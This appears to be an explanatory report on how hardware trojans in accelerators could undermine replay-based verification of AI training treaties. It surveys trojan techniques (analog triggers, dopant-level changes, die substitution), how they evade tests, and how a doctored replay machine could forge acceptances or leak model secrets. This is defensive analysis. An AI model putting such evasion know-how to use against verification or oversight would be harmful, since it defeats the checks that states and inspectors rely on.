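# Hardware trojans and untrusted chip fabrication in the verification of AI training

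## Chip manufacture and the replay of training runs

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuits during design, manufacture or packaging. The altered chip can pass its tests and work normally until a particular condition activates the change. Concern about hardware trojans grew as chip companies came to rely on outside factories, and for a long time it centred on weapons and communications equipment. Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have extended that concern to the verification of AI training. If rival states agreed to limit the training of powerful AI systems, each would want evidence that the other was complying. One proposed method is a replay, in which an inspector re-executes a sampled part of a declared training run and compares the result with the recorded one. The replay is reliable only if the machine that performs it is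 reliable, and the most suitable machine may contain chips that the inspected state's own industry designed and built.

Technical papers call the inspector the verifier and the inspected state the prover. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes the worst case, in which the prover acts together with all of its domestic companies. A chip designer's reputation with its customers then gives the verifier little assurance, since the designer may be working for the prover.

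### From specification to circuit board

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI training and use; the best known are graphics processing units (GPUs). Design starts with a specification, which sets requirements such as speed, memory and power draw. Engineers then describe the chip's circuits in code, using a hardware description language. Design software translates the code into a netlist, a list of standard cells (small ready-made circuits such as inverters) and the connections among them. Other software places the cells and routes the connections, producing a layout file that describes the chip's geometry, usually in the GDSII format. The designer sends this file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips from other companies' designs.

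The foundry turns the layout into masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, and uses them to print the circuits onto a silicon wafer. A packaging plant cuts the wafer into dies, mounts each good die on a base with external connections and, for an accelerator, sets stacks of memory beside it. An assembler then solders the package onto a board, along with power regulators and storage for firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions.

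Several companies share this work for Nvidia's H100, an American accelerator released in 2022. Nvidia controls the specification, the description code and the layout, though it depends on other firms' design software. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the masks and wafers and joins the die to its memory, which comes mainly from South Korea. Contract manufacturers build the boards. TSMC also fabricates the H100's successors. Nvidia has no direct control over the silicon between sending off the layout file and receiving finished parts.

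Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese counterpart. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the next model, the Ascend 960, is due on the market in 2027. Huawei controls the design but does not usually name its foundry. American export rules cut it off from TSMC in 2020, and the obvious manufacturer is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor supports this. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that SMIC made that chip on its N+3 process. If SMIC also makes the Ascend chips, a single country controls both their design and their manufacture.

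Most defences against hardware trojans assume that at least one party is honest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that hardware security research often distrusts the manufacturer or the assembly plant but trusts the designer. An honest designer can supply a correct layout to compare with the finished chip. An inspector examining a rival's accelerator may have no correct layout, because the designer could have put the trojan there. The inspector then has to establish both that the silicon matches the layout and that the layout matches the hardware description code, with nothing added. Rerunning the design software is a poor way to check the layout against the code, because the software does not always produce the same output twice and needs a lot of computing power. The paper cites a figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel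 on a single modern design.

### How a replay works

The proposal to use replays to check agreements on AI training comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). It adapted "proof of learning", a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let developers prove that they had trained a model themselves. Checking an arms-control agreement is harder because a state that has broken it knows the true training history, unlike a thief who claims someone else's model. The state may also spend more computing power on a false history than the training itself used.

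A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that training changes in small steps. At each step, the accelerators process a batch of data and calculate how to adjust the weights, and an optimizer (the rule for updating them) applies the adjustment. From time to time, the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the optimizer's internal state.

A replay begins with a commitment. The inspected state computes a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint, of the ordered batches, and of the code and settings, and hands over only the hashes. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a record, but nobody can feasibly construct a different record that gives the same string. The inspected state can no longer change its account, and the inspector has learned nothing about the contents. Next the inspector picks a segment at random, say the *k* steps that follow checkpoint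 *W<sub>i</sub>*. The inspected state loads that checkpoint and the matching batches into the replay machine, which confirms that they fit the hashes. The machine then performs the *k* steps and obtains its own version of the next checkpoint, *W′<sub>i+k</sub>*. The replay succeeds if

‖*W<sub>i+k</sub>* − *W′<sub>i+k</sub>*‖₂ < ε,

that is, if the distance between the recorded weights and the recomputed ones stays below a tolerance ε. Ideally the inspector sees nothing except the verdict.

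If the inspected state cannot produce a record that matches its hash, it has failed outright. But Cankaya notes that a result outside the tolerance can mean either a false declaration or a technical fault, and that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation.

Replaying only a sample of the training segments reduces the computation needed for an inspection. If a fraction *p* of the segments is false and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 300 checks and 1 per cent of the segments false, that is 95.1 per cent, however large the training run. This is the chance of detection only if a replay of a false segment always exposes it. If a replay does so with probability *q*, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which for *q* = 0.1 is about 26 per cent in the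 same example. If the replay machine confirms whatever the inspected state declared, *q* is zero and no number of samples helps. The obvious purpose of a trojan in a replay machine is to cause such false acceptances, in which a replay confirms an untrue declaration.

Even perfect hardware would not prevent every kind of fraud. Baker and colleagues distinguish faithfulness (the declared program does produce the declared result) from uniqueness (nobody could feasibly have produced the declaration without running that program). Replaying a run tests only faithfulness. A country under inspection could splice together the records of two different runs so that only the segment joining them is false. If one segment in ten thousand is false, 300 random checks would find it about 3 per cent of the time. The country could also submit "training" code that copies a finished answer out of the data. Proposed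 remedies include verifiably random starting weights and data order, and tests light enough to run on every segment. Researchers have tried these only in limited experiments.

### What later work changed

Shavit's design relied on the accelerators for part of the evidence. Firmware on each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would collect hashes from a sample of chips, and the inspected state would have to account for each hash with a committed training history. Shavit acknowledged that a chipmaker colluding with the inspected state could build in a way to turn off the logging.

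Newer proposals therefore gather evidence outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats replay as one of several "off-chip" methods, alongside devices that tap the cables between machines and sensors that measure power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using passive optical splitters to copy all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that separate devices can hash it. Its feasibility analysis extends to clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators. These taps suit AI models in everyday use better than training, because the traffic that identifies a training run flows between accelerators inside the building, at far higher rates. To verify training, an inspector would need faster taps inside the building or a perimeter around the whole cluster. Where taps work, a doctored accelerator can no longer suppress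 the record of what crossed the cable, but verification then depends on trusting the machine that later replays it.

Shavit proposed replaying training segments on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists segment replay and the neutral cluster among methods for verifying treaties, and MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of its earlier work still recommends re-running a fraction of logged activity on mutually trusted hardware. In that earlier work, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart were less hopeful about getting such hardware, calling it "a tall order". Cankaya drops the requirement for mutually trusted hardware and has each side bring digital equipment that it alone trusts, with the machines checking one another's answers.

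Shavit recommends tracking every wafer from the foundry through cutting and packaging to the final owner, but puts full protection against supply-chain attacks beyond the scope of the paper. The paper observes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the class that efficient training needs. Packaging is less concentrated and so harder to monitor. Custody records show where a chip has been, but even a complete record would not reveal a trojan that entered with the layout file.

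### Why the inspector may want the same chip

Shavit's tolerance ε exists because repeated training does not give identical numbers. Computers store fractions to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the sum. Accelerators split long sums among thousands of circuits working at once, and the order can vary from run to run unless the software fixes it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports short tests in which two runs began from the same model with the same random seed. Their losses, a measure of the model's error, agreed for two steps and diverged at the third. The tests used no settings for deterministic arithmetic, so an inspector could get closer agreement than these default results show. The divergence explains why a replay covers short segments. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying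 the training of scientific models, also relies on a few steps from a committed state being reproducible up to rounding, while whole runs from different random starting points end in different and equally valid weights.

Software can set the order of additions on a given chip, but different chip models can still return different results for the same sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of four products, 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001, which should equal 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020, while Nvidia's L40S, an accelerator from a later generation, returns 0. The circuits that multiply matrices on the two chips handle the intermediate sums differently, and the programmer has little control over this. Errors of this size build up over many steps.

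Sources disagree somewhat about how much the hardware itself causes differences in results between chips. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable AI inference (the running of trained models), attributes most differences between chip generations to how software schedules the work. Even so, it requires everyone who runs or checks a computation to use an identical GPU model. *DiFR* (2025), also about inference, reaches the compatible conclusion that a checker can demand exact equality only when the model, software and device are all fixed, and must otherwise use statistical comparison.

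A tolerance wide enough to absorb the differences between an Ascend and an H100 also gives the inspected state room to deviate on purpose. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), that room could be used to hide messages in the outputs, change the software without reporting it or slip extra computations into a batch. Nobody has established how much forbidden training could fit within a realistic tolerance, but an inspector has good reason to want a narrow one. The simplest way to narrow it is to replay the segment on the chip model that did the training.

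This preference can lead the inspector to use the rival's own chips. If a Chinese laboratory trained its model on Ascend chips, a matching replay machine would also contain them. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may want to run the same kind of chip as the inspected state, but that a hardware backdoor could compromise the test. They add that off-chip verification was supposed to avoid dependence on such chips.

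The inspector has alternatives to using identical chips. *Verde* (2025) presents a library of common AI operations that fixes the order of arithmetic across different GPUs, though the inspected state would have to train with that library from the start. Software on an ordinary processor can also imitate an accelerator's rounding, but it runs much more slowly. Badash and colleagues used this method to reproduce matrix products bit for bit for three Nvidia designs, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* extends it to whole language models, for inference only. Identical chips are therefore not strictly necessary, though they remain much more convenient for training at full scale.

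### Two guarantees and three origins

A replay has to satisfy two parties that distrust each other. The inspector needs protection from deception, which mainly requires a low rate of false acceptance. The inspected state needs to keep its model weights, training data and code secret, even though the replay machine handles all of them. The tolerance for leaks is very small. Cankaya argues that even a few bits could matter if they escape from equipment that the inspector programmed. Each guarantee depends on a trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the check to be valid. Trust in a device is unilateral if only one side has confidence in it and mutual if both rivals do. Which guarantee is at risk depends largely on who made the replay machine.

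If the inspector's own industry made the machine that replays the training run, the inspector can trust the verdict, but the inspected state has to worry about hidden transmitters and secrets encoded in the output. It can respond by keeping the machine in a sealed room and controlling every signal that leaves. In the trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose, the inspector supplies and operates the chips, while the inspected state supervises the work and restricts communication. The weak point is that arithmetic can differ between brands of chip. Unless the training used the inspector's brand, the inspector must accept a wider tolerance, ask the inspected state to convert its code, or use slow emulation.

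If the inspected state made the machine used for the replay, the rounding matches the original run and the secrets stay on domestic equipment, but the inspector has to check the state's claims on hardware the state could have altered. Choosing the accelerators at random from the state's data centres would defeat a specially doctored batch, but not a change that the designer had put into every chip of that model.

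A machine from a third country may be an acceptable compromise for rivals who both trust the supplier. Rival major powers, however, each have to consider whether the other has influenced or infiltrated the foundry. Cankaya proposes a strict rule that a party should never trust a digital chip that its own country did not fabricate and assemble, even after inspecting it. Under that rule, a third country's machine would not satisfy either side without further checks.

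Real accelerators can be hard to classify because they may be designed in one country and fabricated in another. When a Chinese inspector examines an American laboratory, the H100s there were designed in the inspected country and made in a third, Taiwan. When an American inspector examines a Chinese laboratory that trained on imported H100s, the chips were designed in the inspector's own country but still made in Taiwan, so under Cankaya's rule even the Americans could not fully trust them. With an Ascend made by SMIC, an American inspector could trust neither the design nor the fabrication.

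## How hardware trojans work

Chip designers, foundries and packaging plants can all add a hardware trojan, but they can make different kinds of changes. Most trojans in the research literature have two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that activates the trojan, such as a particular value on a set of wires, a series of events, a temperature or a radio signal. The payload is what the trojan does once activated. Some trojans have no trigger and are always active.

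A trigger keeps the payload dormant while the manufacturer tests the chip, and it lets the attacker choose when to activate it. The trigger also takes up space. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) explains that a more elaborate trigger is harder to set off by accident but disturbs the surrounding circuit more, which makes it easier to find by inspecting the chip or measuring its power use.

A trojan is also deliberate by definition. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a study for Germany's agency for cybersecurity innovation, that the same change without the intent would be a random fault. An inspector who found a suspicious circuit might therefore struggle to prove that someone had put it there on purpose.

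### Where trojans enter and what they do

Chip designers buy some of their circuits from other companies as ready-made blocks, supplied as description code, a netlist or finished layout. A trojan in one of these blocks can influence the rest of the chip only through the files that the designer brings in. Design software has a wider reach because it processes the whole chip. But its supplier does not know in advance what customers will design, so a corrupt tool would have to analyse each design and insert the trojan automatically. Sisejkovic and colleagues cite a recent study that did this with standard design tools. A trojan can also enter through the library of standard cells or through an employee who edits the design directly.

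Once the layout file leaves the designer, an attacker can alter it in transit or in the foundry's storage. The foundry, or the outside firm that makes its masks, can change the pattern for a single layer. Process engineers can also change how the factory treats the silicon without altering the layout. The circuit is fixed by the time the chip reaches a packaging plant, but the plant can mount an antenna beside the die or add another component. Distributors can swap the finished device for a different one.

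Trojans also differ in their effects. Some produce wrong results by changing a stored value or the outcome of a calculation. Others leak secrets through a channel that may be as faint as a variation in power use. According to Yang and colleagues, the first published fabrication-stage trojan added about 100 gates to an encryption circuit and encoded the secret key in the chip's current draw. The attacker had to be physically present to read it. A trojan can also cause a denial of service. Sisejkovic and colleagues give the example of a processor that stops executing instructions after it receives a particular sequence of them.

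A slower form of sabotage is to change the manufacturing process so that transistors wear out early. Researchers have worked out the theory but did not make such a chip, according to Yang and colleagues. The damage would vary from chip to chip, and nobody could predict exactly when each would fail. The sabotage would also be hard to prove, since a defender would have to destroy and measure many chips to reconstruct the process settings.

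The effects that matter most for a replay are wrong results and leaks, and both require the attacker to understand the chip. An attacker can cause random errors by attaching a gate to a random wire, but a trojan that changes one chosen result has to connect to the right circuit. An attacker who did not design the chip must first work out what its parts do, which is called reverse engineering.

### Added digital logic

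The most familiar trojans are small digital circuits added to the design. The simplest have a combinational trigger, which depends only on the signals present at that moment. *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Jain, Zhou and Guin, 2021) describes a basic example. One gate takes several of the chip's internal signals as inputs and outputs 1 only when all of them are 1. A second gate, the payload, then changes a value elsewhere in the circuit. The attacker picks signals that are rarely 1, and each extra input makes the trigger less likely to fire by accident.

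A sequential trigger also has memory, so it can respond to a history of events. It may count occurrences of a rare condition and activate the payload only when the count reaches a set number, or it may start a clock at one occurrence and activate the payload after a fixed delay. To set off the trojan, test engineers would have to produce the right condition many times, or produce it once and then run the chip for long enough. Jain and colleagues add that foundries often run the production tests themselves, so a malicious foundry could look at the test patterns and choose a trigger that those patterns never set off.

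A small circuit can carry a powerful payload. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a processor trojan that King and colleagues presented in 2008. An attacker who sent the machine one specially written network message gained unlimited access to its memory and could change its programs.

Most published trojans of this kind are inserted in the hardware description code. This is easy for a dishonest designer, who can add a few lines to a large body of code and let the design software place and connect the trojan. Adding such a trojan is harder for a foundry, which usually has only the layout. Becker and colleagues argue that the foundry may not find enough room for the extra gates or a practical way to wire them in. Comparing photographs of the chip's layers with the original layout also reveals added wires and transistors quite reliably,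 but it doesn't expose a dishonest designer's trojan, which is already in that layout.

### A2 and the analog trigger

Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan designed the A2 trojan to be small enough for a foundry to fit into a finished layout. Designers normally leave gaps between standard cells for wiring, and the cells typically cover only 60 to 70 per cent of the area. A conventional counter needs too many cells to hide easily in those gaps, so A2 counts with electric charge instead.

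Its trigger contains a capacitor, a component that stores charge, connected to an existing wire in the chip. Each time the wire switches between 0 and 1, some charge moves onto the capacitor. Charge also leaks away continuously. If each switch raises the voltage by Δ*V*, the wire switches *f* times a second and leakage lowers the voltage by λ volts a second, the voltage can climb only while

*f* Δ*V* > λ.

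Each switching event raises the voltage on a capacitor, though by less as the capacitor fills. Occasional switching leaves the voltage near zero, but a rapid burst pushes it past a threshold and activates the payload. When the burst ends, the charge drains away and the trigger resets.

Yang and colleagues targeted the OR1200, an open-source processor much simpler than those in desktop computers. The payload changed the single bit that determines whether a program has an ordinary user's rights or full control of the machine. For the trigger, they chose a wire that switches when a program divides by zero. Normal software has no reason to do this many times in quick succession, but an attacker's program can do it without special rights. A second version of the trojan required bursts of switching on two different wires.

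Digital simulators cannot represent the slow build-up of charge, and simulating a whole processor at the electrical level takes too long. Yang and colleagues therefore had the chip made in a 65-nanometre process and tested ten copies at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Both versions of the trojan worked on every chip at every temperature. In separate measurements, the trigger circuits took about 7 to 14 switches on average to activate, depending on the type of circuit and the switching rate. In one series, the triggers on two of the ten chips failed to activate at the slowest rate, so manufacturing variation does affect this kind of trojan. An attacker could also exploit sensitivity to temperature by designing a trigger that works only in the cold.

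The trigger is about the size of one or two ordinary cells, and one more small gate connects it to the bit it changes. A digital circuit with the same function needed 91 cells. Yang and colleagues report that the whole trojan takes up less than 0.08 per cent of the chip's area.

A2 also passed its designers' tests. Five standard benchmark programs, run at all six temperatures, never activated either version. The processor drew between 16 and 24 milliwatts while running them, and repeated measurements varied by up to 3 microwatts. In simulation, the trigger used at most half a microwatt, and the extra delay on the wire was 1.2 picoseconds, compared with a clock period of about 4,000 picoseconds.

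These results are strong evidence that the trojan works but weaker evidence that it would escape detection. Five programs are a small sample of what a processor might run, and Yang and colleagues assessed most other detection methods by reasoning about them, not by testing them. They had also designed the chip layout themselves, so they already knew which wire and bit to use. A foundry would have to convert the layout back into a netlist and simulate it to find suitable targets. The team considers this feasible because standard verification software does the conversion and they located the bit in a netlist without meaningful names, but they did not try the attack on a layout someone else had designed.

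They expect more complex processors to give an attacker more wires to choose from, though duplicated circuits would make the trojan harder to control. That difficulty would probably be greater on an accelerator, which has thousands of parallel arithmetic units. They recommend trusted circuits that monitor the chip while it runs as a defence. Hou, He and colleagues (2018) explored detecting analog trojans on the chip itself in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*. An inspector could not rely on such a detector if the rival had built it, because whoever adds the trojan could also alter the detector.

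### Dopant-level trojans

Three years before A2, Becker and colleagues showed that a trojan need not add any circuitry. Pure silicon is a poor conductor, so foundries add traces of other elements called dopants. One type of dopant supplies extra electrons and the other leaves a shortage of them, and a transistor works because regions of the two types lie next to each other. If the foundry puts the wrong type in a small region, a transistor can end up permanently connected or permanently cut off. The logic gate that contains it may then give the same output whatever its inputs are. A subtler change can weaken a transistor without disabling it. In either case, the wires and transistor outlines stay exactly where the layout puts them.

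A foundry could almost certainly do this. Some companies already use a very similar technique to protect commercial chips from copying, because it misleads anyone who tries to work out the circuit from photographs.

The main demonstration used a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use the output of such generators to make encryption keys. This one produces each 128-bit output by encrypting an internal value under an internal key, both 128 bits long and frequently changing. The trojan fixes the whole key, and all but *n* bits of the value, at constants that the attacker knows. The outputs still look random because encryption turns even slightly different values into very different outputs, but the attacker has only 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities to try instead of 2<sup>128</sup>. Becker and colleagues tested *n* = 32, which leaves about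 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to search.

The trojan alters four of the 32 transistors in each storage cell that it fixes at a constant value. With *n* = 32, there are 224 such cells, so it alters 896 transistors and adds none.

Intel's design includes a self-test that runs each time the chip powers up. The test feeds the generator a known input and compares a 32-bit checksum of the output with the correct one. Becker and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can search for constants that give the right checksum, which takes about two billion attempts on average. The altered generator also passed the statistical tests for randomness published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

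The trojan's success against the self-test depended partly on a security decision by Intel. Most chips contain test circuitry that lets engineers read the storage cells directly, but Intel left it out of the generator so that attackers could not use it to read secrets. With that circuitry, engineers would probably have noticed that 224 cells never changed.

A second demonstration left every output correct, so no test that looks only at outputs could find the trojan. Becker and colleagues took part of an encryption circuit designed to resist power analysis, in which an attacker infers a secret key from small changes in power use. They altered two gates to draw more current for certain data. In simulated measurements, someone who knew the pattern could pick out the right key with a correlation of 0.997. The standard power-analysis attacks they tried worked no better than on the unmodified circuit.

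Becker and colleagues edited layouts made from a freely available library of standard cells and simulated the results, but they did not manufacture either trojan. They also assumed, without testing it on a chip, that the changes would be practically invisible to anyone who photographed the layers.

That assumption was wrong. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues from Mitsubishi Electric and Ritsumeikan University made the dopant types visible with a scanning electron microscope and with a focused ion beam. They used passive voltage contrast, a technique that engineers already used to find chip faults. The beam leaves electric charge on the exposed surface, and the charge drains differently depending on the type of silicon underneath, so some spots look brighter than others. The team had no dopant trojan to examine, so it used a test chip with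 an anti-copying technique based on the same principle.

To get these pictures, an examiner has to strip the chip down to the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors, which destroys the chip. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that removing and imaging these lower layers costs 16 times as much as stopping at the metal wiring. The method works on commercial chips as well as test chips. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside*, a 2017 article on failure analysis, includes an electron microscope image that shows doping contrast across an area about 0.8 millimetres square on an Opteron processor. But in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) expect uniformly good dopant-sensitive images of an entire die to be costly and difficult to obtain, so they left them out of their study. An inspector can therefore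 detect dopant trojans, but only by paying for this kind of imaging.

It is also hard to give a dopant trojan an elaborate trigger, because the attacker can only alter existing transistors. The trojan therefore usually operates all the time, which gives tests more chances to reveal it unless its outputs look normal, as they do in both of Becker's examples. Yang and colleagues mention a partial solution, a dopant trojan that takes effect when the supply voltage dips. They treat the need to control the power supply as a limitation, but it would be less of one for an inspected state that hosted the replay machine in its own building.

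### Substituting the whole die

An attacker can also put a different chip in the package instead of modifying the original. From the outside, a buyer can see little more than the package's markings and electrical connections. If the replacement fits those connections and behaves like the original, the buyer will not notice a difference and the circuit board will work as before. The trojan does not have to fit into gaps in the original chip's layout, so its trigger can be any size.

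Substitution also bypasses checks made earlier in the supply chain. An inspector might verify the layout file and even watch the foundry process the wafers, but those checks don't cover a die that enters at the packaging plant. Becker and colleagues similarly note that even if a trusted factory makes the chips, doctored ones could still join the supply chain later.

The hard part is making the replacement. A competent team could design an imitation of a simple controller chip. Imitating an accelerator is much harder, because the false die would have to match the original's speed, power use and exact rounding, and only a few foundries can make such chips. An outsider would practically have to recreate the product. The original designer could instead send the foundry two versions of the layout, one clean and one with a trojan, and have the packaging plant use dies made from the second for selected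 orders. An inspector who cut open chips from the ordinary stock would then not find the trojan.

Accelerator packages contain several dies, including stacks of memory, so the substituted part need not be the main processor. A packaging plant could also add a small extra component. Sisejkovic and colleagues rate such changes as having less potential impact than changes to the design, because the people who make them have no direct access to the circuit. A crude substitution is also easier to discover than a dopant change. The wrong die has a different layout throughout, so an inspector who has a correct layout for comparison can detect it by opening one package. If the false die differs from the real one by only a few cells, detecting it is as hard as detecting any other added circuit.

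### What the attacker needs

The four approaches make different demands on an attacker who does not control the whole supply chain:

| Change | Access | Timing | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added digital logic | Description code, netlist or a purchased block | During design | Possibly one engineer, if reviewers miss the addition |
| Analog trigger | Layout file and enough knowledge of the circuit to choose a wire | Before the foundry makes the masks | Possibly one specialist, or more if an insider has to explain the design |
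| Dopant change | Masks or process steps inside the foundry | Before or during wafer production | Probably several foundry staff |
| Substituted die | A second chip, a foundry to make it and a packaging line | After wafer production | A design team as well as staff at two kinds of plant |

Estimates of how many people it takes to insert a trojan are rough, because researchers have built trojans in laboratories and have not infiltrated working factories. The best-supported estimate is for changes to the layout file. Dorschel and colleagues note that one person with access to the layout can replace a standard cell with another from the same library, including one that looks almost identical under a microscope, and normal production will carry the change through to the chip. They say that changes to masks or process settings often require wider collusion or visible departures from routine. A2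 falls somewhere between the two, since it also enters through the layout file but needs a custom circuit that no library contains.

Sisejkovic and colleagues tried to quantify the effort each attack takes. They score the amount of reverse engineering from 1 (for hardware description code) to 5 (for a finished device), and halve the score if the attacker works unobserved on its own premises. An outside design house that alters the code scores 0.5. A foundry scores 1.5 for altering the layout and 2 for changing dopants, and a distributor that swaps devices scores 2.5. The scores rank the attacks but don't measure hours or money. The ranking is plausible because an attacker who gets into the process earlier has less to reverse-engineer.

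Like much hardware security research, the scores are based on the assumption that the chip's owner is honest. Most of the difficulty disappears if the owner is the attacker, because the owner's engineers know what every wire does, have months to prepare the change, and can disguise a trojan as a debugging feature or a design error.

Sisejkovic and colleagues suspect that several insiders working together may be more likely than the lone attacker most research assumes. In their example, an employee reveals what a chip is for, a design house adds the trojan, a packaging plant mounts an antenna to activate it, and another insider installs the chip in the intended machine. A private conspirator would have trouble recruiting all these people, but a government that can give orders to its chip companies would not. Its main concern would be that each additional participant might talk. It would therefore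 do better to have a few of the designer's engineers make the change, which the foundry would then unknowingly reproduce in every chip. A state that wanted to tamper with a foreign company's accelerator would not have the designer's help, and would have to rely on people inside the foundry or the packaging plant.

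## What a modified accelerator could do to a replay

A trojan in a replay machine could undermine an inspection in four ways. It could cause a false acceptance, in which the replay appears to confirm a false declaration, or a false alarm, in which the replay contradicts a true one. It could leak the inspected state's model weights, training data or code. Or it could make the machine break down, so that the replay gives no usable result. The table shows who would want each outcome.

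| Outcome | Inspector's industry made the machine | Inspected state's industry made the machine | Third country made the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | The inspected state would want it, but would have to infiltrate its rival's supply chain | The inspected state, to hide a violation | The inspected state, if it can bribe, pressure or infiltrate the supplier |
| False alarm | The inspector's government, if it wants a pretext to accuse its rival or demand more access | The inspected state, to make inspectors doubt every alarm | A supplier that would profit from a quarrel between the rivals |
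| Leakage | The inspector's government, to steal the model | Nobody in charge of the design, though a foreign foundry or a disloyal employee might | The supplier, for its own use or on the inspector's behalf |
| Breakdown | The inspector's government has little to gain | The inspected state, to delay or avoid checks | Anyone who wants the agreement to fail |

### False alarms, breakdowns and leaks

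A modified accelerator can easily cause false alarms, because any error that pushes the result past the tolerance ε will trigger one. Even if only one honest segment in a thousand fails, an inspection that replays 300 segments has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. An inspector can replay a failed segment again, preferably on a different machine, before accusing anyone.

A trojan that makes the machine break down would be much simpler than one that forges a result. Random breakdowns would only slow the inspection, so the inspected state would gain much more from a machine that failed only on false segments. The state could hide a trigger in the training data for those segments before committing to the record, and the machine would stop whenever it processed that data. The inspector would then see what looked like an ordinary fault instead of a mismatch. The best answer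 is probably for the inspector to insist on a verdict for every sampled segment, however many machines that takes, and to treat repeated failures on the same segment as suspicious.

A modified accelerator could leak secrets from a replay only if it had a way to send them out of the machine, such as the reported result. A pass-or-fail verdict carries one bit, but if the machine reports the distance between the two checkpoints as a 32-bit number, it could hide up to 32 bits there. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is too much to steal through the verdicts. But an encryption key or a few important training settings would fit in a handful of reported distances. Scher and Thiergart suggest that in some futures the information inside a replay could be as sensitive as the location of a country's nuclear weapons.

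Unmodified hardware can also leak information. NC State University (2025) describes a hardware vulnerability called GATEBLEED that can reveal information about an AI system's training data. In models that divide their work among sub-networks called "experts", it can also reveal which experts responded to a query. Proof that a machine contained no trojan would therefore not be enough to reassure the inspected state.

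### The logic of false acceptance

Let *H* be the checkpoint that unmodified hardware would reach by replaying a segment. If the declaration is false, *H* normally lies outside the tolerance around the declared checkpoint *W<sub>i+k</sub>*. To cause a false acceptance, the machine has to report some other checkpoint *W′* such that

‖*W<sub>i+k</sub>* − *W′*‖₂ < ε ≤ ‖*W<sub>i+k</sub>* − *H*‖₂.

Correct arithmetic produces *H*, so the machine can produce *W′* only if it has information about the declared result or its chips alter the calculation in the same way as the chips in the original run did.

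The simplest replay machine compares its own checkpoint with the declared one, so it holds the declared result in memory. A trojan could copy that result over the one the machine computed, or change the verdict from fail to pass. Hiding the declared result from the machine prevents this. The order of the replays then matters, because the declared end of one segment is the starting checkpoint of the next. A machine that replayed the later segment first would already have the declared result for the earlier one.

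A designer cannot build the declared result into the chip, because the chip is designed before the training run happens. The inspected state would have to deliver the result later, most obviously through the material it loads for the replay. The commitment does not prevent this, because the state can hide a message in its training data before hashing the record. But even if the state had falsified only one segment, the message would have to contain a whole checkpoint, which for the 70-billion-weight model is 140 gigabytes plus the optimizer's internal state.

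If the training chips and the replay chips have been altered in the same way, the state does not have to send the replay machine any extra information. Suppose that every chip in both the training cluster and the replay machine contains the same trojan, which changes the calculation whenever certain patterns appear in the data. The original run then produces a checkpoint that unmodified chips would not reach from the declared code and data. The replay machine encounters the same patterns, makes the same changes and reaches the same checkpoint. Hiding the declared result from the replay machine would not help the inspector, because the machine does not need it to reproduce the checkpoint.

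This approach has serious drawbacks for the inspected state. It would have to put the trojan in thousands of chips, and investigators could examine any that reached a foreign customer. The trigger would have to depend only on the data, since a trojan that responded to temperature or to a count of past operations would probably act at different moments in the original run and the replay. A replay on another make of chip could expose the alteration if it changed the results by more than the tolerance for comparing unlike chips. Finally, nobody appears to have shown how a small circuit that changes a few numbers in a declared run could enable the state to conduct a forbidden one.

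### Why errors are easy and forgeries are hard

Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that researchers at the University of Toronto cut an AI model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent by flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory. A trojan that changed one multiplication at the right moment could do similar damage.

During training, such an error spreads. One wrong product changes a layer's output, which changes the loss and therefore the updates to a large share of the weights. The next step starts from those altered weights and moves them further from the correct result. The attacker can choose when the error happens but has very little control over its effect on the trained model. An inspector may also be able to catch the error by checking the machine's matrix products algebraically on a separate processor.

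A false acceptance requires the calculation to end at one particular place. A rough estimate shows how unlikely that is to happen by chance. If a model has *N* weights, and errors scatter the result evenly through a ball of radius *r* around the honest checkpoint, the chance of landing within ε of the declared one is at most

(ε/*r*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

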